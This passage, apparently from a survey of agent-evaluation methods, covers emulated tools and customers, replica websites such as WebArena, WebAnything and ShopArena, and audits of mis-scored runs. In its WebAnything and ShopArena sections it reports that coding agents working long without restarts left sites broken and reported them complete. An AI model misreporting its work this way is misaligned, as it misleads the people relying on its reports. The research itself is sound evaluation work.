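The models ran with reasoning switched off in the main experiment, which may have lowered their scores, since working through code step by step should help a model predict what the code does. With reasoning on, DeepSeek's score nearly doubled, but the other six models gained at most about 2 points, and none of the seven exceeded 25%. All seven are older than today's leading models, so a current emulator may do better. The 4-billion-parameter model that Liu, Hui and colleagues trained for the task reached about 27% on the state-changing calls, which suggests that specialised training helps but does not solve the problem.

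In other respects the benchmark was easier than ordinary use. Every model had the tool's code and a complete, accurate record of the state. The two toolkits described earlier mostly work from descriptions, schemas and partial histories, so their emulators have to guess rules that these models could read. Each prediction also started from the true state, so mistakes never carried over to the next call. However, EnvScaler, an automated system, generated the coded environments, and their rules may differ from those of commercial software. The 10 to 23% figure is therefore best read as a result for one controlled set of tools, not as the error rate of any particular emulator. It is still strong evidence against assuming that a fluent emulator keeps accurate records.

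### Several calls in a row

Most agent tasks need more than one change. Take the best model's rate of 23% and suppose that errors in successive calls are independent. The probability that an emulator updates the state correctly three times in a row is then

0.23 × 0.23 × 0.23 ≈ 0.012

or about 1%. Independence is unlikely to hold exactly, because some tools are easier to emulate than others and a task may use the same easy tool three times. If every task contained only easy calls or only hard ones, the emulator could get all three right in as many as 23% of tasks. The type of call also matters. Gemini got 81% of the single-change calls right in the larger set, and at that rate three in a row would succeed about 53% of the time.

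In a real test, each prediction also starts from whatever state the emulator has kept, so an early error can carry over into later calls.

Some errors in the state an emulator stores don't affect the test result. If the test checks whether the agent refuses to refund an item the customer never bought, the evaluator can decide as soon as the agent calls the refund tool or declines to, so nothing the emulator stores afterwards can change the result. An error is also harmless if it is in a field that no later call reads and the evaluator doesn't check.

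Only the values that can affect a test's result need to be accurate. In the refund example, the balance and the log must be right because a later call may read the balance and the evaluator may check the log, but the stock figure can be wrong. The tester can supply or check the important values with ordinary code and let the emulator write the rest. This works less well for open-ended tests, because the tester doesn't know in advance which records the agent will look at.

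### Simulated tools compared with real ones

*EnvSimBench* compares models with code that another system generated. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated tools with Lark, a commercial office suite with chat and calendars. To simulate each tool, a language model writes a program, which then generates the responses.

The researchers first called the real tools through test accounts and recorded the replies. They included many requests that should fail, such as those with a missing field, an out-of-range number or two contradictory settings, because documentation often omits the rules for these cases. A language model then wrote Python code to reproduce the recorded behaviour, including changes to stored data.

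To check the simulated tools, the researchers took 50 recorded calls to Lark's 14 tools, half of which had succeeded and half of which had failed. They rebuilt the state before each call so that the simulated tool wouldn't fail just because a user or calendar was missing. They then replayed the call, and a language model judged whether each response was a success or a failure. The baseline, which the paper calls "Vanilla", simulated the same tools from their documentation alone. The paper doesn't specify whether the baseline ran as code or had a model write each reply.

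| Result over 50 real calls | From documentation only | Coded from real calls |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the real tool | 29 (58%) | 47 (94%) |
| Accepted a call that really failed | 8 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Rejected a call that really succeeded | 13 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

The baseline's 58% agreement with the real tool is poor, since random guessing would agree about half the time. The baseline rejected more than half of the valid calls, which Wang and colleagues attribute to restrictions it had made up. The same fault led several models in *EnvSimBench* to reject valid wildlife sightings. Wrongly rejecting calls makes a good agent look bad, but the researchers consider the opposite error more harmful, since a tool that accepts an invalid request hides a mistake the agent would make on the live system.

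The coded tools' wording was also much closer to Lark's. They scored 0.87 on METEOR, a measure of text similarity that runs from 0 to 1, while the baseline scored 0.32. The wording matters to an agent because Lark's replies contain specific error codes, and the baseline tended to return generic error messages.

The result is encouraging, but it covers only one of the benchmark's twelve personal applications. With only 50 calls, an observed rate of 94% is compatible with a true rate of about 84 to 98%. The paper also doesn't say that these calls were kept apart from the recordings used to write the code. The table measures only whether a call succeeded or failed, so a simulated tool could agree on all 50 calls and still store the wrong meeting time. The comparison does show that documentation alone left out much of what the simulation needed, and that recorded behaviour supplied it. It can't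 show whether code is better than direct emulation, because the two versions also had different information.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* compares emulators with real output on a larger scale. The Qwen Team's benchmark contains 2,170 responses from real environments, about 13% of them from tools. A judge model, GPT-5.2, compares each prediction with the real response and gives the prediction the same five kinds of ratings that the team used in training. The team averages the ratings and rescales them to a maximum of 100.

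GPT-5.4 had the best score on tool responses, 70.1. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 68.2, about the same as the general Qwen model it was built on (68.3). Its special training raised its average over all seven kinds of environment by about 4 points, but none of that gain came from tools. Search was the hardest to emulate, with a best score of 37.8, because the model would have to know what the web contained on the day of the query. The scores are average ratings, not percentages of correct responses, and a response with perfect format and one false number can still score well.

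The judge requires an exact match only where the content is fixed, as when a command prints a file that the agent has just written. For times and process numbers, it accepts any valid value. It also accepts plausible content for things that existed before the agent started, such as the installed version of a program. This is sensible when the detail doesn't affect the task, but a customer's starting balance also falls into this category, and a plausible but incorrect balance could affect the result of a refund test.

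Two features of the comparison limit what it can add to *EnvSimBench*. Each prediction follows a real history, so the emulator's earlier mistakes don't build up. The judge model is given only the responses, so a wrong state goes undetected unless the response reveals it. The team tried three judge models, which ranked the emulators in nearly the same order but gave noticeably different scores, so the comparison is better for choosing between emulators than for deciding whether one is accurate enough.

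### Useful for training, unproven for testing

The best evidence for emulated tools comes from training agents. Li, Inan and colleagues started with about 5,000 example conversations between customers and service agents, and had GPT-5 and o4-mini write 90,000 more to train smaller models. GPT-5 and o4-mini also wrote the tools' responses, without running any of the tools. The researchers then tested the trained agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, in which ordinary code runs the tools.

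Before training, Qwen3-8B completed 23.8% of the tasks on average. Training on the original examples alone raised this to 35.7%, and training on the invented conversations raised it to 49.3%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, improved from 36.9% to 58.9%, ahead of GPT-4o at 54.2%. The invented tool responses were evidently good enough for the models to learn skills that worked with coded tools.

But in those conversations, the stronger models wrote the agent's actions as well as the tools' responses, so part of the gain may come from copying a better agent. A second experiment tested emulation more directly. The agent chose its own actions, while o4-mini replied as the environment and decided at the end whether the agent had succeeded. This raised Qwen3-8B's score a little further, from 49.3% to 51.0%. On OfficeBench, a set of office tasks that require several applications, it raised the score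 of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 42.6% to 49.6%.

None of this shows that the responses were accurate. Training draws on thousands of conversations, so an occasional incorrect balance may do little harm if most of them reward sensible habits, such as looking up an order before changing it. The researchers can also test the finished agent somewhere else, as they did here, and discard it if training went wrong. In a safety test, however, the emulator's response is part of the evidence, and if it distorts the result, there may be no later test to correct the error before release.

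An experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* shows that an emulator can be useful for training without being accurate. The Qwen Team trained search agents in deliberately fictional worlds. The emulator might start from the premise that 430 people had moved to Mars by 2030, then invent news articles and population records to fit. Because the answers didn't exist anywhere else, the agent had to search instead of relying on what it already knew. On WideSearch, a benchmark of real web searches, its score for individual facts rose from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 after the same early stretch of training with a live search engine. The fictional web was therefore better for training than the real one, but it couldn't be used to measure how often an agent returns true facts about the real world.

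### Emulated customers

Many tests emulate the user as well as the tools. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, ordinary code runs the tools of an airline and a shop, while a language model plays the customer according to written instructions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models in the customer role with 451 people, who played the same customers in 165 tasks and dealt with the same agent. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, which shows how much results vary between groups.

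They measured four kinds of behaviour: how the customer writes, how much information each message contains, how the customer seeks clarification, and how the customer reacts to the agent's errors. For each measure they compared the model's figure M with the human figure H:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

A score of 100 means the human and model figures are equal. If 30% of human messages expressed uncertainty and 10% of the model's did, the score would be 100 × 20 / 40, or 50. Each figure describes the customers as a group, so a model could score well on politeness by making every customer moderately polite, even though some real customers are curt and others effusive.

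The researchers combined the four behaviour scores, a score for task outcomes and a score for the customer's ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, so 92.7 is a more realistic maximum than 100.

The emulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They tended to give all the details at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly adapted when the agent made a mistake, whereas people would object. In the lamp example, an emulated customer might open with the order number, the item and a request for store credit. A real one might write only that they returned "the lamp" and ask where the money is. An agent that guesses the order number instead of asking would do well with the first customer but could refund the wrong order for the second. Zhou and colleagues conclude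 that emulated customers create an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with people.

For a tester who only wants a success rate, the outcome measure matters most. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with emulated customers, p̂_sim, and with human ones, p̂_human, at each level:

ECE = Σ_b (|S_b| / N) × |p̂_sim(b) − p̂_human(b)|

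S_b is the set of tasks at level b, and N is the total number of tasks. This measure is close to the fidelity gap defined earlier, but it averages the sizes of the differences and ignores their direction. It was 0.081, or about 8 percentage points, when groups of people were compared with each other. It was only slightly worse with GPT-4o as the customer, at 0.096, and was 0.172 with GPT-5.1.

The combined index would have led this tester to choose GPT-5.1, which scored 73.5 against GPT-4o's 71.2, even though GPT-4o's success rates were closer to the human ones. GPT-5.1 reacts to errors much more as people do, and GPT-4o's writing style is far from human, so a tester who wants to see how an agent copes with an angry customer might reasonably prefer GPT-5.1. Outside the GPT series, more capable models did not reliably have a higher index, so a tester can't simply pick the most capable one.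 The four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

Emulated customers also rated agents more generously than people did. After each conversation, people and models answered the same questions about the agent, such as how efficient it was and whether they would use it again. GPT-5.1's ratings were too high by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed, and by 18% of the scale overall. A company that relied on such ratings could release an agent that its customers dislike.

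The people in this study were paid participants following written instructions. They had no money or flight at stake, so actual customers may be more impatient or confused. Later audits found faults in τ-bench's scoring and some of its tasks. The same faults affected the people and the models, so the comparison between them remains useful, but the success rates are less reliable.

Seshadri and colleagues (2026) also studied emulated customers, using τ-bench's shop tasks and participants in four countries. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. If a company changes both its agent and the customer model, a 5-point improvement may come entirely from an easier customer. Keeping the same customer model rules this out, but the new agent may still have improved only at serving customers who behave like the emulated one,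 for example by giving their order number in the first message.

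## How copies of websites are built and reset

A language model that emulates a tool often replies correctly but stores the wrong data. A website replica largely avoids this problem because it runs real web software, and every page the agent opens draws on the same database. The hard part is obtaining the software, since few companies share their websites' code.

### WebArena: open-source software with imported data

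Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for such replicas in *WebArena*. They sorted about 200 examples from their own browsing histories into categories and picked the four most prominent: online shops, discussion forums, sites for developing software together, and systems for managing a site's content. They set up one site for each category, using open-source software of the kind that runs many live sites. The software-development site, for instance, runs on GitLab's own code. They then imported samples of data from real sites and added a map, a calculator, a notepad, a copy of the English Wikipedia and some user manuals.

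The sites come in Docker containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs, so it runs the same way on any machine. A script restores the sites to a fixed starting state.

One of WebArena's 812 tasks is to ask on a forum whether you need a car in New York. The tester first runs the reset script, which restores the forum's posts and accounts to their original state. The agent then receives the task and its first observation, which consists of the page's address, the open tabs and the page's content. The tester can supply the content as a screenshot, raw HTML or an accessibility tree, a compact list of the page's elements with their roles and text. WebArena numbers the elements, so the agent can press an "Add to Cart" button numbered 1582 with the action "click 1582".

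The agent opens the New York forum, types the question and submits it. The forum's own code saves the post. If the agent goes back to the list of posts, the new one should be there, because the list and the post come from the same database. After the agent stops, the evaluator finds the address of the latest post and checks that the post belongs to the New York forum and that its text contains "a car in NYC".

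The tester has to reset the site before each run because changes made by one agent can affect the next agent's task. One task asks the agent to delete all reviews by a scammer called Yoke, and once one agent has done so, the next has nothing to delete. Another asks when the user last bought shampoo, and the correct answer changes if an agent bought some in an earlier run.

Zhou and colleagues describe the transitions as deterministic, meaning that each site's code fixes what an action does in a given state. But a reset restores only what the tester has saved, and web software also reads the computer's clock. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days and the saved order has a delivery date of 1 March. A refund request would succeed in a test on 20 March but fail on 20 April, unless the tester also sets the clock back.

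WebArena's shop is a complete, working shop, but its rules for orders and accounts come from the open-source software it runs on, not from a company such as Amazon. A test on it therefore can't show whether an agent can handle a particular company's rules.

### Other ways to obtain a website

A company that sells web software can give testers access to the actual product, so nobody has to guess its rules. WorkArena, a 2024 benchmark of office tasks, runs on instances of ServiceNow's business software that ServiceNow hosts. However, the vendor may update the software between two tests or withdraw it, and the method works only for products whose makers agree to take part.

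Developers can write an imitation of a well-known consumer site by hand, as they did for REAL, a 2025 benchmark. They can match the site's layout and main functions while leaving out anything that would make two runs differ, such as changing advertisements. But programming each function takes labour, and features such as refunds work only as far as someone has programmed them.

Recording a site's pages and playing them back takes less work. World of Bits did this in 2017, and WARC-Bench does it now. The recorded pages can be exact down to the wording, but *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent can do only what the recording covers. If the person who recorded a shop searched for "lamp", the replay may have nothing to return for "kettle". A plain recording also has no database. An agent that refunds the lamp may reach a recorded confirmation page, but the customer's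 balance page will still show the balance from the day of the recording.

Coding agents can now write whole sites, and projects differ mainly in what they give the agent to work from. WebArena-Infinity uses software manuals, while VeriEnv has an agent recreate real websites in working code. Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *ShopGym* that sites generated in these ways may miss the layouts and odd cases of real shops. They are promoting a rival method, but the objection is reasonable, since manuals describe how software should behave and tend to omit what goes wrong. In both their system and WebAnything, an agent explores the live site before building starts.

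### WebAnything: a local version of a named site

WebAnything begins with a site's address. An agent called the Explorer–Builder opens the site in a browser and collects three kinds of evidence: the structure and appearance of the pages, resources such as images and fonts, and the site's responses to actions. The responses form a list of triples, each with the observation before an action, the action and the observation after it:

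E_b = {(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1})}, for t = 1 to N

The agent records different states of the same page as separate observations. For example, a menu counts as two observations, one closed and one open, because the copy has to reproduce both.

The same agent then writes the local site. It uses the recorded layout to decide where things go and the triples to decide what the buttons and filters must do. A "site contract" lists the pages, workflows and results that the copy has to include. If the recordings don't show what a required result should be, the agent is supposed to check the live site instead of inventing something plausible. The finished copy keeps its own data, so an item saved on one page can appear on another, and the tester can restore the starting data before each task.

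Once the builder has tested its own work, the system freezes that version and passes it to a verifier, a separate agent that works outside the builder's conversation and can't edit the code. The verifier operates the copy in a browser and compares the results with the recordings and the contract. If the recordings prove the copy wrong, the verifier reports the page, the action, the expected result and the actual one, and the builder fixes the copy. If the recordings don't settle whether the copy is wrong, the builder revisits that part of the live site. The verifier then checks the new version.

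In the copy of Ctrip, a travel site, for example, the verifier found faults in five areas: the handling of invalid logins, the destination search, saved favourites, draft bookings and the reset. The last three involved a database on a read-only file system, so the copy couldn't save changes properly. The builder corrected all five, and the verifier confirmed this on a new version.

Xie and colleagues examined 219 pairs of reports in which the builder's own checks had passed, to see how often the verifier disagreed. The verifier passed 56 (26%), failed 139 (63%), and recorded the other 24 (11%) as blocked at the live site.

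Only 39 of the 139 failures, or 18% of all the pairs, come with concrete evidence of a particular defect, so the 63% is not the builder's error rate. These 39 involve 22 sites, and in all but one of them, the two agents may have checked different versions of the copy, different sets of pages, or the same pages under different conditions. For example, on the copy of ACCA's site, the builder passed all 334 buttons and links it tried, while the verifier tried 336 and failed 11 because a cookie banner blocked them.

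The one closely matched case is the copy of a site called Stashmedia. The builder had reported no broken images and no requests to outside servers on 25 pages, but the verifier found broken images and outside requests on three archive pages of the same version. Xie and colleagues did not measure the verifier's own accuracy, so some of the other failures may be false alarms, and some of the 56 passes may hide defects. Even so, the records are a good reason not to trust a coding agent's report that its website works. Savadikar and colleagues also found that some agents that worked for a long time without a restart left a shop partly broken and reported it complete.

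### ShopArena: a new shop from an anonymous description

ShopArena, the part of ShopGym that builds the websites, writes a description of a live shop and uses it to build a different shop. Most of the team works at Shopify, which hosts online shops.

First, an ordinary program downloads the shop's home page, public catalogue and policy pages. A planning agent reads these and divides the exploration into small jobs, such as adding a product to the cart and changing the quantity. A new agent takes on each job, browses the live shop and writes down what it finds, leaving out the names of brands, products and people. A language model then merges the notes into a specification made up of a manual in plain English, a structured list of features and some statistics.

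The source website in the team's published example is a cookware shop with 164 products and a median price of $59.99. The manual records that a collection page first shows 24 products, that a "Load more" button adds all the rest at once, and that the cart slides in from the right. It lists the home page's sixteen sections in order but doesn't name the shop.

From here on, the system works only from the specification. Language models invent a product range to match the statistics, and the shop's name comes from a list that the team has screened to exclude existing brands. Coding agents then write the site feature by feature, in this order: the home page, collections, product pages, cart, search and filters, and policy pages. In each round, a new agent reads the current code and the latest criticism from disk, edits the code and stops. A program checks that the site builds and that its pages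 load, and another agent inspects the site in a browser and writes the criticism for the next round. Starting a new agent each round keeps working histories short, because agents with long histories had built broken shops and reported them as complete.

Seven of the shops each needed 17 to 26 rounds. The checks triggered 88 repairs to appearance or quality and 26 to functions, including 13 for broken links or page addresses and 8 for carts that behaved incorrectly.

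The specification is readable, so a tester can check it for details that would identify the original shop, and can also edit it. For example, a tester who suspects that an agent overlooks products behind a "Load more" button could change the specification to ask for numbered pages and build a second shop without revisiting the live one. The two shops would probably differ in other small ways. When Savadikar and colleagues built one shop three times from the same specification, counts such as the number of clickable elements varied by up to about 8%.

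### What a generated site costs

| | WebAnything | ShopArena |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A local version of a named site | A new shop modelled on one or more live shops |
| Sites built | 244, in 14 fields | 10 with invented products, 3 with real product data |
| Recorded cost of model calls per site | $2.63 on average, $1.60 at the median (84 sites) | $58 to $61 with GPT-5.5 (six runs, two shops) |
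| Human work per site | None on record after the initial setup (85 sites) | 60 minutes in the first batch, about 10 in the latest |

The cost figures for WebAnything and ShopArena aren't directly comparable. WebAnything's is more than twenty times lower, but it excludes the cost of running the browsers and some calls to GPT-6 Astra for which the team had no price, so the true cost is higher by an unknown amount. ShopArena's cost depends heavily on the model. The building stage cost $8.47 in a single run with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, compared with $46 to $48 with GPT-5.5, though the GLM-5.2 run took 4.5 hours instead of two or three.

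The 244 sites are those whose home page answered a request and produced a screenshot, though two of the screenshots, for Cohere and United Airlines, are blank. The team looked more closely at 113 of the sites and found no confirmed problem with the presentation of 70. The other 131 received no further review. Of the 85 sites with a full construction history, 59 are recorded as passed, 15 as blocked by the live site and 6 as failed, and the reports for the other 5 are missing. The pool is therefore best treated as a large set of candidates from which a tester still has to select working copies.

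Human labour may still make the copies work better. In another project, WebHarbor, people and coding agents build the copies together. Xie and colleagues ran 30 planned interaction tests on both projects' copies of five sites. WebHarbor's copies passed 23 and WebAnything's passed 19, even though WebAnything's looked more like the originals, so appearance was a poor guide to function in this comparison. Five sites are too few for a firm ranking.

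### Rules that the browser never shows

A live website's backend, the code and database behind it, stays on the company's servers. An agent exploring the site never sees the state stored there, so WebAnything's triples contain observations (o) and actions (a) but no states (s).

Suppose the explorer returns a lamp ten days after delivery, and the page shows a credit of $40. That recording is consistent with a return limit of 14 days, 30 days, or none at all, and with the shop either restocking the lamp or throwing it away. In general, many transition functions produce the same recorded triples but differ on actions that nobody recorded. The builder has to choose one, and the choice can change a test's result. An agent that correctly refuses a refund on day 20, because the live shop's limit is 14 days, would fail in a copy whose builder had guessed 30.

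More exploration eliminates some of the candidates, but some rules appear only after a long wait, many attempts or a visit from a second account. For example, a site might lock an account after five wrong passwords or accept a voucher only once per customer. In a milder, real case, ShopArena's agents discovered that the cookware shop had set up a newsletter pop-up, but it never appeared while they were browsing. The specification therefore lists a pop-up without describing it, and the coding agents have to invent one or leave it out. The manual also mentions a threshold for free shipping without giving the amount.

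Explorers also have to avoid the most consequential actions. An explorer that placed orders and demanded refunds on a live shop would cause the harm that the copies are meant to prevent. Xie and colleagues advise against collecting passwords, personal information or payment details. ShopArena's shops have no login and only a mock checkout, and its shopping tasks end when the right items are in the cart. Explorers therefore record the least about payments, refunds and account changes, where an agent's mistakes do the most harm.

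A separate verifier doesn't solve this problem. It checks the copy against the recordings and the contract, so it will pass a wrong guess about a rule that appears in neither. Sending the builder back to the live site helps only if the verifier notices the open question and a browser can show the answer.

WebArena has the opposite weakness, since its shop has a full set of working rules, but they aren't those of any particular company. Which weakness matters depends on the test. A tester can use any complete shop to find out whether an agent checks an order before cancelling it, but needs a company's code, or at least its written rules, to find out whether the agent respects that company's returns policy. A company that tests an agent for its own website usually has both, so, as with emulated tools, it would do better to run its own code than to have a coding agent reconstruct the site from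 outside.

### Keeping a replica in working order

A replica can break without anyone changing it, because its parts come from elsewhere. In *WEB$HELL*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified, a later edition of WebArena's task set. They left out the other 23 because they couldn't download the Wikipedia data those tasks require.

Their best agent completed 67.9% of the 789 tasks, or about 536. On all 812, it would have scored between 66.0% and 68.8%, depending on how many of the 23 missing tasks it completed. Their comparison of agents is still fair, because all the agents were given the same 789 tasks. But comparing the 67.9% with another team's result on all 812 could be off by up to two points, even if the two tests were otherwise identical.

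Some copies also rely on outside services without their builders noticing. VeriEnv's copy of a weather site returned a server error when Xie and colleagues cut it off from the internet, because one of its pages needed data from an external service. The copy would fail in the same way if that service changed or closed. A copy that contacts outside servers also isn't fully separate from the live environment, which matters if the test is meant to contain a badly behaved agent. Running the copy offline before the first test reveals both problems.

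The reset also needs to be tested. The tester makes a change, confirms that it persists, resets the site and confirms that the change is gone. Xie and colleagues tested resets only where the change had worked. On the five WebAnything sites from the comparison with WebHarbor, there was only one reset to check, and it succeeded. On five other sites from their pool, all five resets succeeded. The researchers restored the sites with code written for the evaluation, so these results don't show that every copy has a reliable reset of its own.

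Resets also affect how many tests a team can run. If two agents share a website, one may see the other's posts or buy the last item in stock, so agents that change things need separate copies. Savadikar and colleagues report that a WebArena installation takes up about 60 GB and its databases are slow to restore, while one of their ShopArena shops takes up about 600 MB. With the smaller shops, they ran 24 agents at once and finished 192 runs in about 25 minutes. Much of the difference in size is because WebArena includes several large applications, while the ShopArena figure is for a single shop.

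Even a replica that works perfectly becomes outdated as the live site changes. Xie and colleagues have not tested how well their copies match the live sites over time, and rebuilding a copy may not be possible. When they revisited 12 pages on five live sites for new comparisons, they could use only four of the pages. Apartments and Discogs blocked access or required proof that the visitor was human, and LinkedIn showed its public or login pages instead of the intended ones.

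Scores from the old and updated versions of a replica don't measure the same thing, so a tester who needs to follow an agent's progress over time has to keep the old version and run each new agent on both. Other teams may be unable to repeat the test if the copy contains a company's text, images and branding. Xie and colleagues warn that public access to a page doesn't give permission to redistribute it. They suggest releasing the construction software and deciding site by site, according to the licences, whether to release the copies.

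## How success is checked on a copied website, and how often the check is wrong

A copied website gives a useful score only if the evaluator correctly decides which runs succeeded. The tester has access to the database behind the copied pages, so if an agent claims to have refunded a desk lamp, the evaluator can look up the order, the customer's balance and the refund log. An outside tester on a live shop sees only what the pages show, and an emulated tool may not have kept those records correctly. Many evaluators make little use of the copy's database.

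### Comparing answers and pages

*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao et al., 2025) provides a harder set of tasks for WebArena's sites and keeps WebArena's methods of checking. If a task asks for information, the evaluator compares the agent's answer with a reference answer in one of three ways. An exact match requires the two texts to be identical, a required-phrase check passes any answer that contains the reference, and a model-judged check uses a language model to judge whether the two mean the same. If the task is to change something, the evaluator reads chosen parts of a page after the run and compares them with the expected values. It can also check the address of the page where the agent stopped.

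If the expected answer is "$40", an exact-match check rejects "The refund was $40". A required-phrase check accepts that answer, but it also accepts one that lists every amount on the page. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) warns of this second weakness. It affects more of WebArena, where *Surfer 2* (2025) counts 176 tasks with a required phrase and only 45 with an exact match.

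A model judge handles different wordings better, but it can accept a wrong answer. In one WebArena task, the agent must find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. One agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge marked it correct.

Miyai and colleagues describe a case in which the evaluator wrongly failed an agent. The task was to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20, and the agent bought one with a 100% rating. It failed because the reference answer lists the task as impossible, on the grounds that the site can't sort by rating and the category has too many products. The fault is in the reference answer, so a better way of comparing texts would not have helped.

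Model judges do better when the instructions specify the form of the answer. On the 24 WebChoreArena tasks that use a model judge, it agreed with human reviewers on 70 of 72 verdicts, and both disagreements were over abbreviated product names. This agreement doesn't make model judges reliable everywhere. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared 12 of them with expert reviews of 1,302 runs, and no judge was best on all five of its benchmarks.

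Checking the result on the site avoids the problem of wording, but the evaluator has to check the right page. *AgentOccam* (2024) lists a forum task for which WebArena's evaluator opens the wrong one. It also lists tasks that ask the agent to draft an email to a shop's owner through the contact form but don't specify whether to send it. The database can show whether the agent sent the message, but that doesn't settle whether the agent did the task correctly.

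### What human reviewers found

Miyai and colleagues ran three agents on 684 WebArena tasks, excluding those that use the map, and reviewed the 229 that all three failed. In 75 of these, the task or its reference answer was wrong or ambiguous, and in another 59 the method of checking was at fault. These 134 tasks are about 20% of the 684, so the researchers estimate that even an excellent agent would score no higher than around 80%. This ceiling is rough because an agent might match a faulty reference answer by luck, and because the review didn't cover the 455 tasks that at least one agent passed, which could also contain faults.

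*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such faults can change a score. The study ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks of a smaller edition of WebArena, in four setups. All four had a memory aid that recorded the agent's progress, two also had written hints about the procedure, and the step limit was either 15 or 25. People then reviewed each run that the evaluator had failed. They disregarded the agent's own claim to have finished and changed the verdict only if the site's state, the screenshots or the final answer showed that the agent had done the task.

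| Setup | Passed by the evaluator | Successful after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no hints | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| 15 steps, hints | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| 25 steps, no hints | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
| 25 steps, hints | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

The reviewers found that 47 of the 468 recorded failures, about one in ten, were actually successes. The number of corrected tasks ranged from 9 to 14 across setups, so evaluator errors do not simply cancel out when a tester compares two agents. With 15 steps, the hints appeared to make no difference, but the review showed that they had added three successes. With 25 steps, the apparent gain of eight tasks shrank to six after review.

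Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, sampled 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and concluded that 23 (15.3%) had been wrongly marked as failures. The agent had succeeded in 16 of these, and the task was broken in the other 7. WebArena accounted for 5 of the 23 wrong verdicts. In one, the agent was marked as failing although it had correctly listed the five posts in a forum's top ten that recommended a single book.

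The same audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, a set of office tasks on ServiceNow's software, where the evaluator reads the stored records directly. This supports checking the database, though with a sample of only 24, the error rate could still be as high as about 14%. Reading the state doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks whose evaluators inspect the final state of the machine, 8 of 57 recorded failures were actually successes, because the agent had solved the task in a way the evaluator's programmers hadn't foreseen.

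All three groups reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores. *AgentRewardBench* gives better evidence of whether checks score agents too high or too low overall, because its experts reviewed every run, including those recorded as successes. They also found that rule-based checks tend to understate how often agents succeed. For a company deciding whether to release an agent, though, recording a failure as a success is usually the more dangerous error, and these audits provide no rate for it.

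### WebArena-Verified

*Surfer 2* corrected 71 of the tasks, including one whose reference answer was 24 orders when the correct number was 21. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks, keeping the websites but replacing the checks.

ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains that the agent now returns a structured answer with separate fields for the kind of operation it performed, whether it succeeded and any data it found. An ordinary program converts variants such as "Jan" and "January" to one form and then requires an exact match, so the benchmark doesn't need a model as a judge. The evaluator checks where the agent went and what it changed by reading a log of the browser's requests and the site's responses. Testers can save this log and rescore an old run after correcting a task.

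The new format also prevents some wrong acceptances. The original evaluator checked only the page's address, so it could pass an agent that opened the right page but never retrieved the data it was supposed to find. However, an agent that does the job can now fail for labeling the operation wrongly, even though a customer would never see the label.

An example in ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* notes shows why wording and content need separate checks. One task required the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. Agents wrote addresses in different ways, so the new version requires the name, state and zip code. The notes include one agent's long address as an example of the formatting problem, but that agent reported only one airport, while the notes' sample answer has two. A reviewer who focused on formatting could have passed the incomplete answer.

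*WebArena Verified* tested its changes on one baseline agent and found that they reduced wrong rejections by about 11%. Taken literally, that would turn 100 wrong rejections into 89, a much smaller effect than raising the success rate by 11 percentage points. Comparing scores also requires knowing which version of the benchmark was used. The paper's abstract describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, while ServiceNow's guide lists 258 tasks in the subset of the same name. To help identify the version, the evaluator stores a checksum, a short code that changes whenever the tasks or the scoring program change.

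### Damage outside the expected change

A check that looks only for the requested change can pass a harmful run. If the evaluator checks only whether the lamp's status is "refunded", it passes an agent that also refunded the kettle. WebArena-Verified can have a similar problem. According to ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* page, the request log check examines only the most recent matching request by default, so an agent that submitted the same valid refund twice might still pass.

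To catch such cases, the evaluator has to compare everything that changed with everything that was allowed to change. Let Δ be the set of changes made during the run, R the changes the task requires and A the changes it permits. A run should pass only if

R ⊆ Δ ⊆ A

The left half means that the agent made every required change, and the right half means that it made no forbidden changes. For the lamp, R contains the refund, and A contains the refund plus harmless bookkeeping, such as an updated login time. The kettle's refund is not in A, so the run fails.

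Several recent benchmarks check both that the agent made the required changes and that it changed nothing else. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to mark five unread invoice emails as read and fails if it also marks an unrelated message. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a correct version in 507 business cases, which exposes duplicate records and changes to unrelated ones. *MobileGym* (2026) compares the whole state of simulated phone apps before and after each run and reports any change outside the expected outcome, such as a message that the user didn't ask the agent to send.

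This kind of comparison covers only the data the tester chose to save. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares database tables before and after a run, but treats notifications as irrelevant because the agent can't see them. That is reasonable for measuring whether an agent can use office software. But in a safety test, a notification to a customer that their account is closed may itself be the harm.

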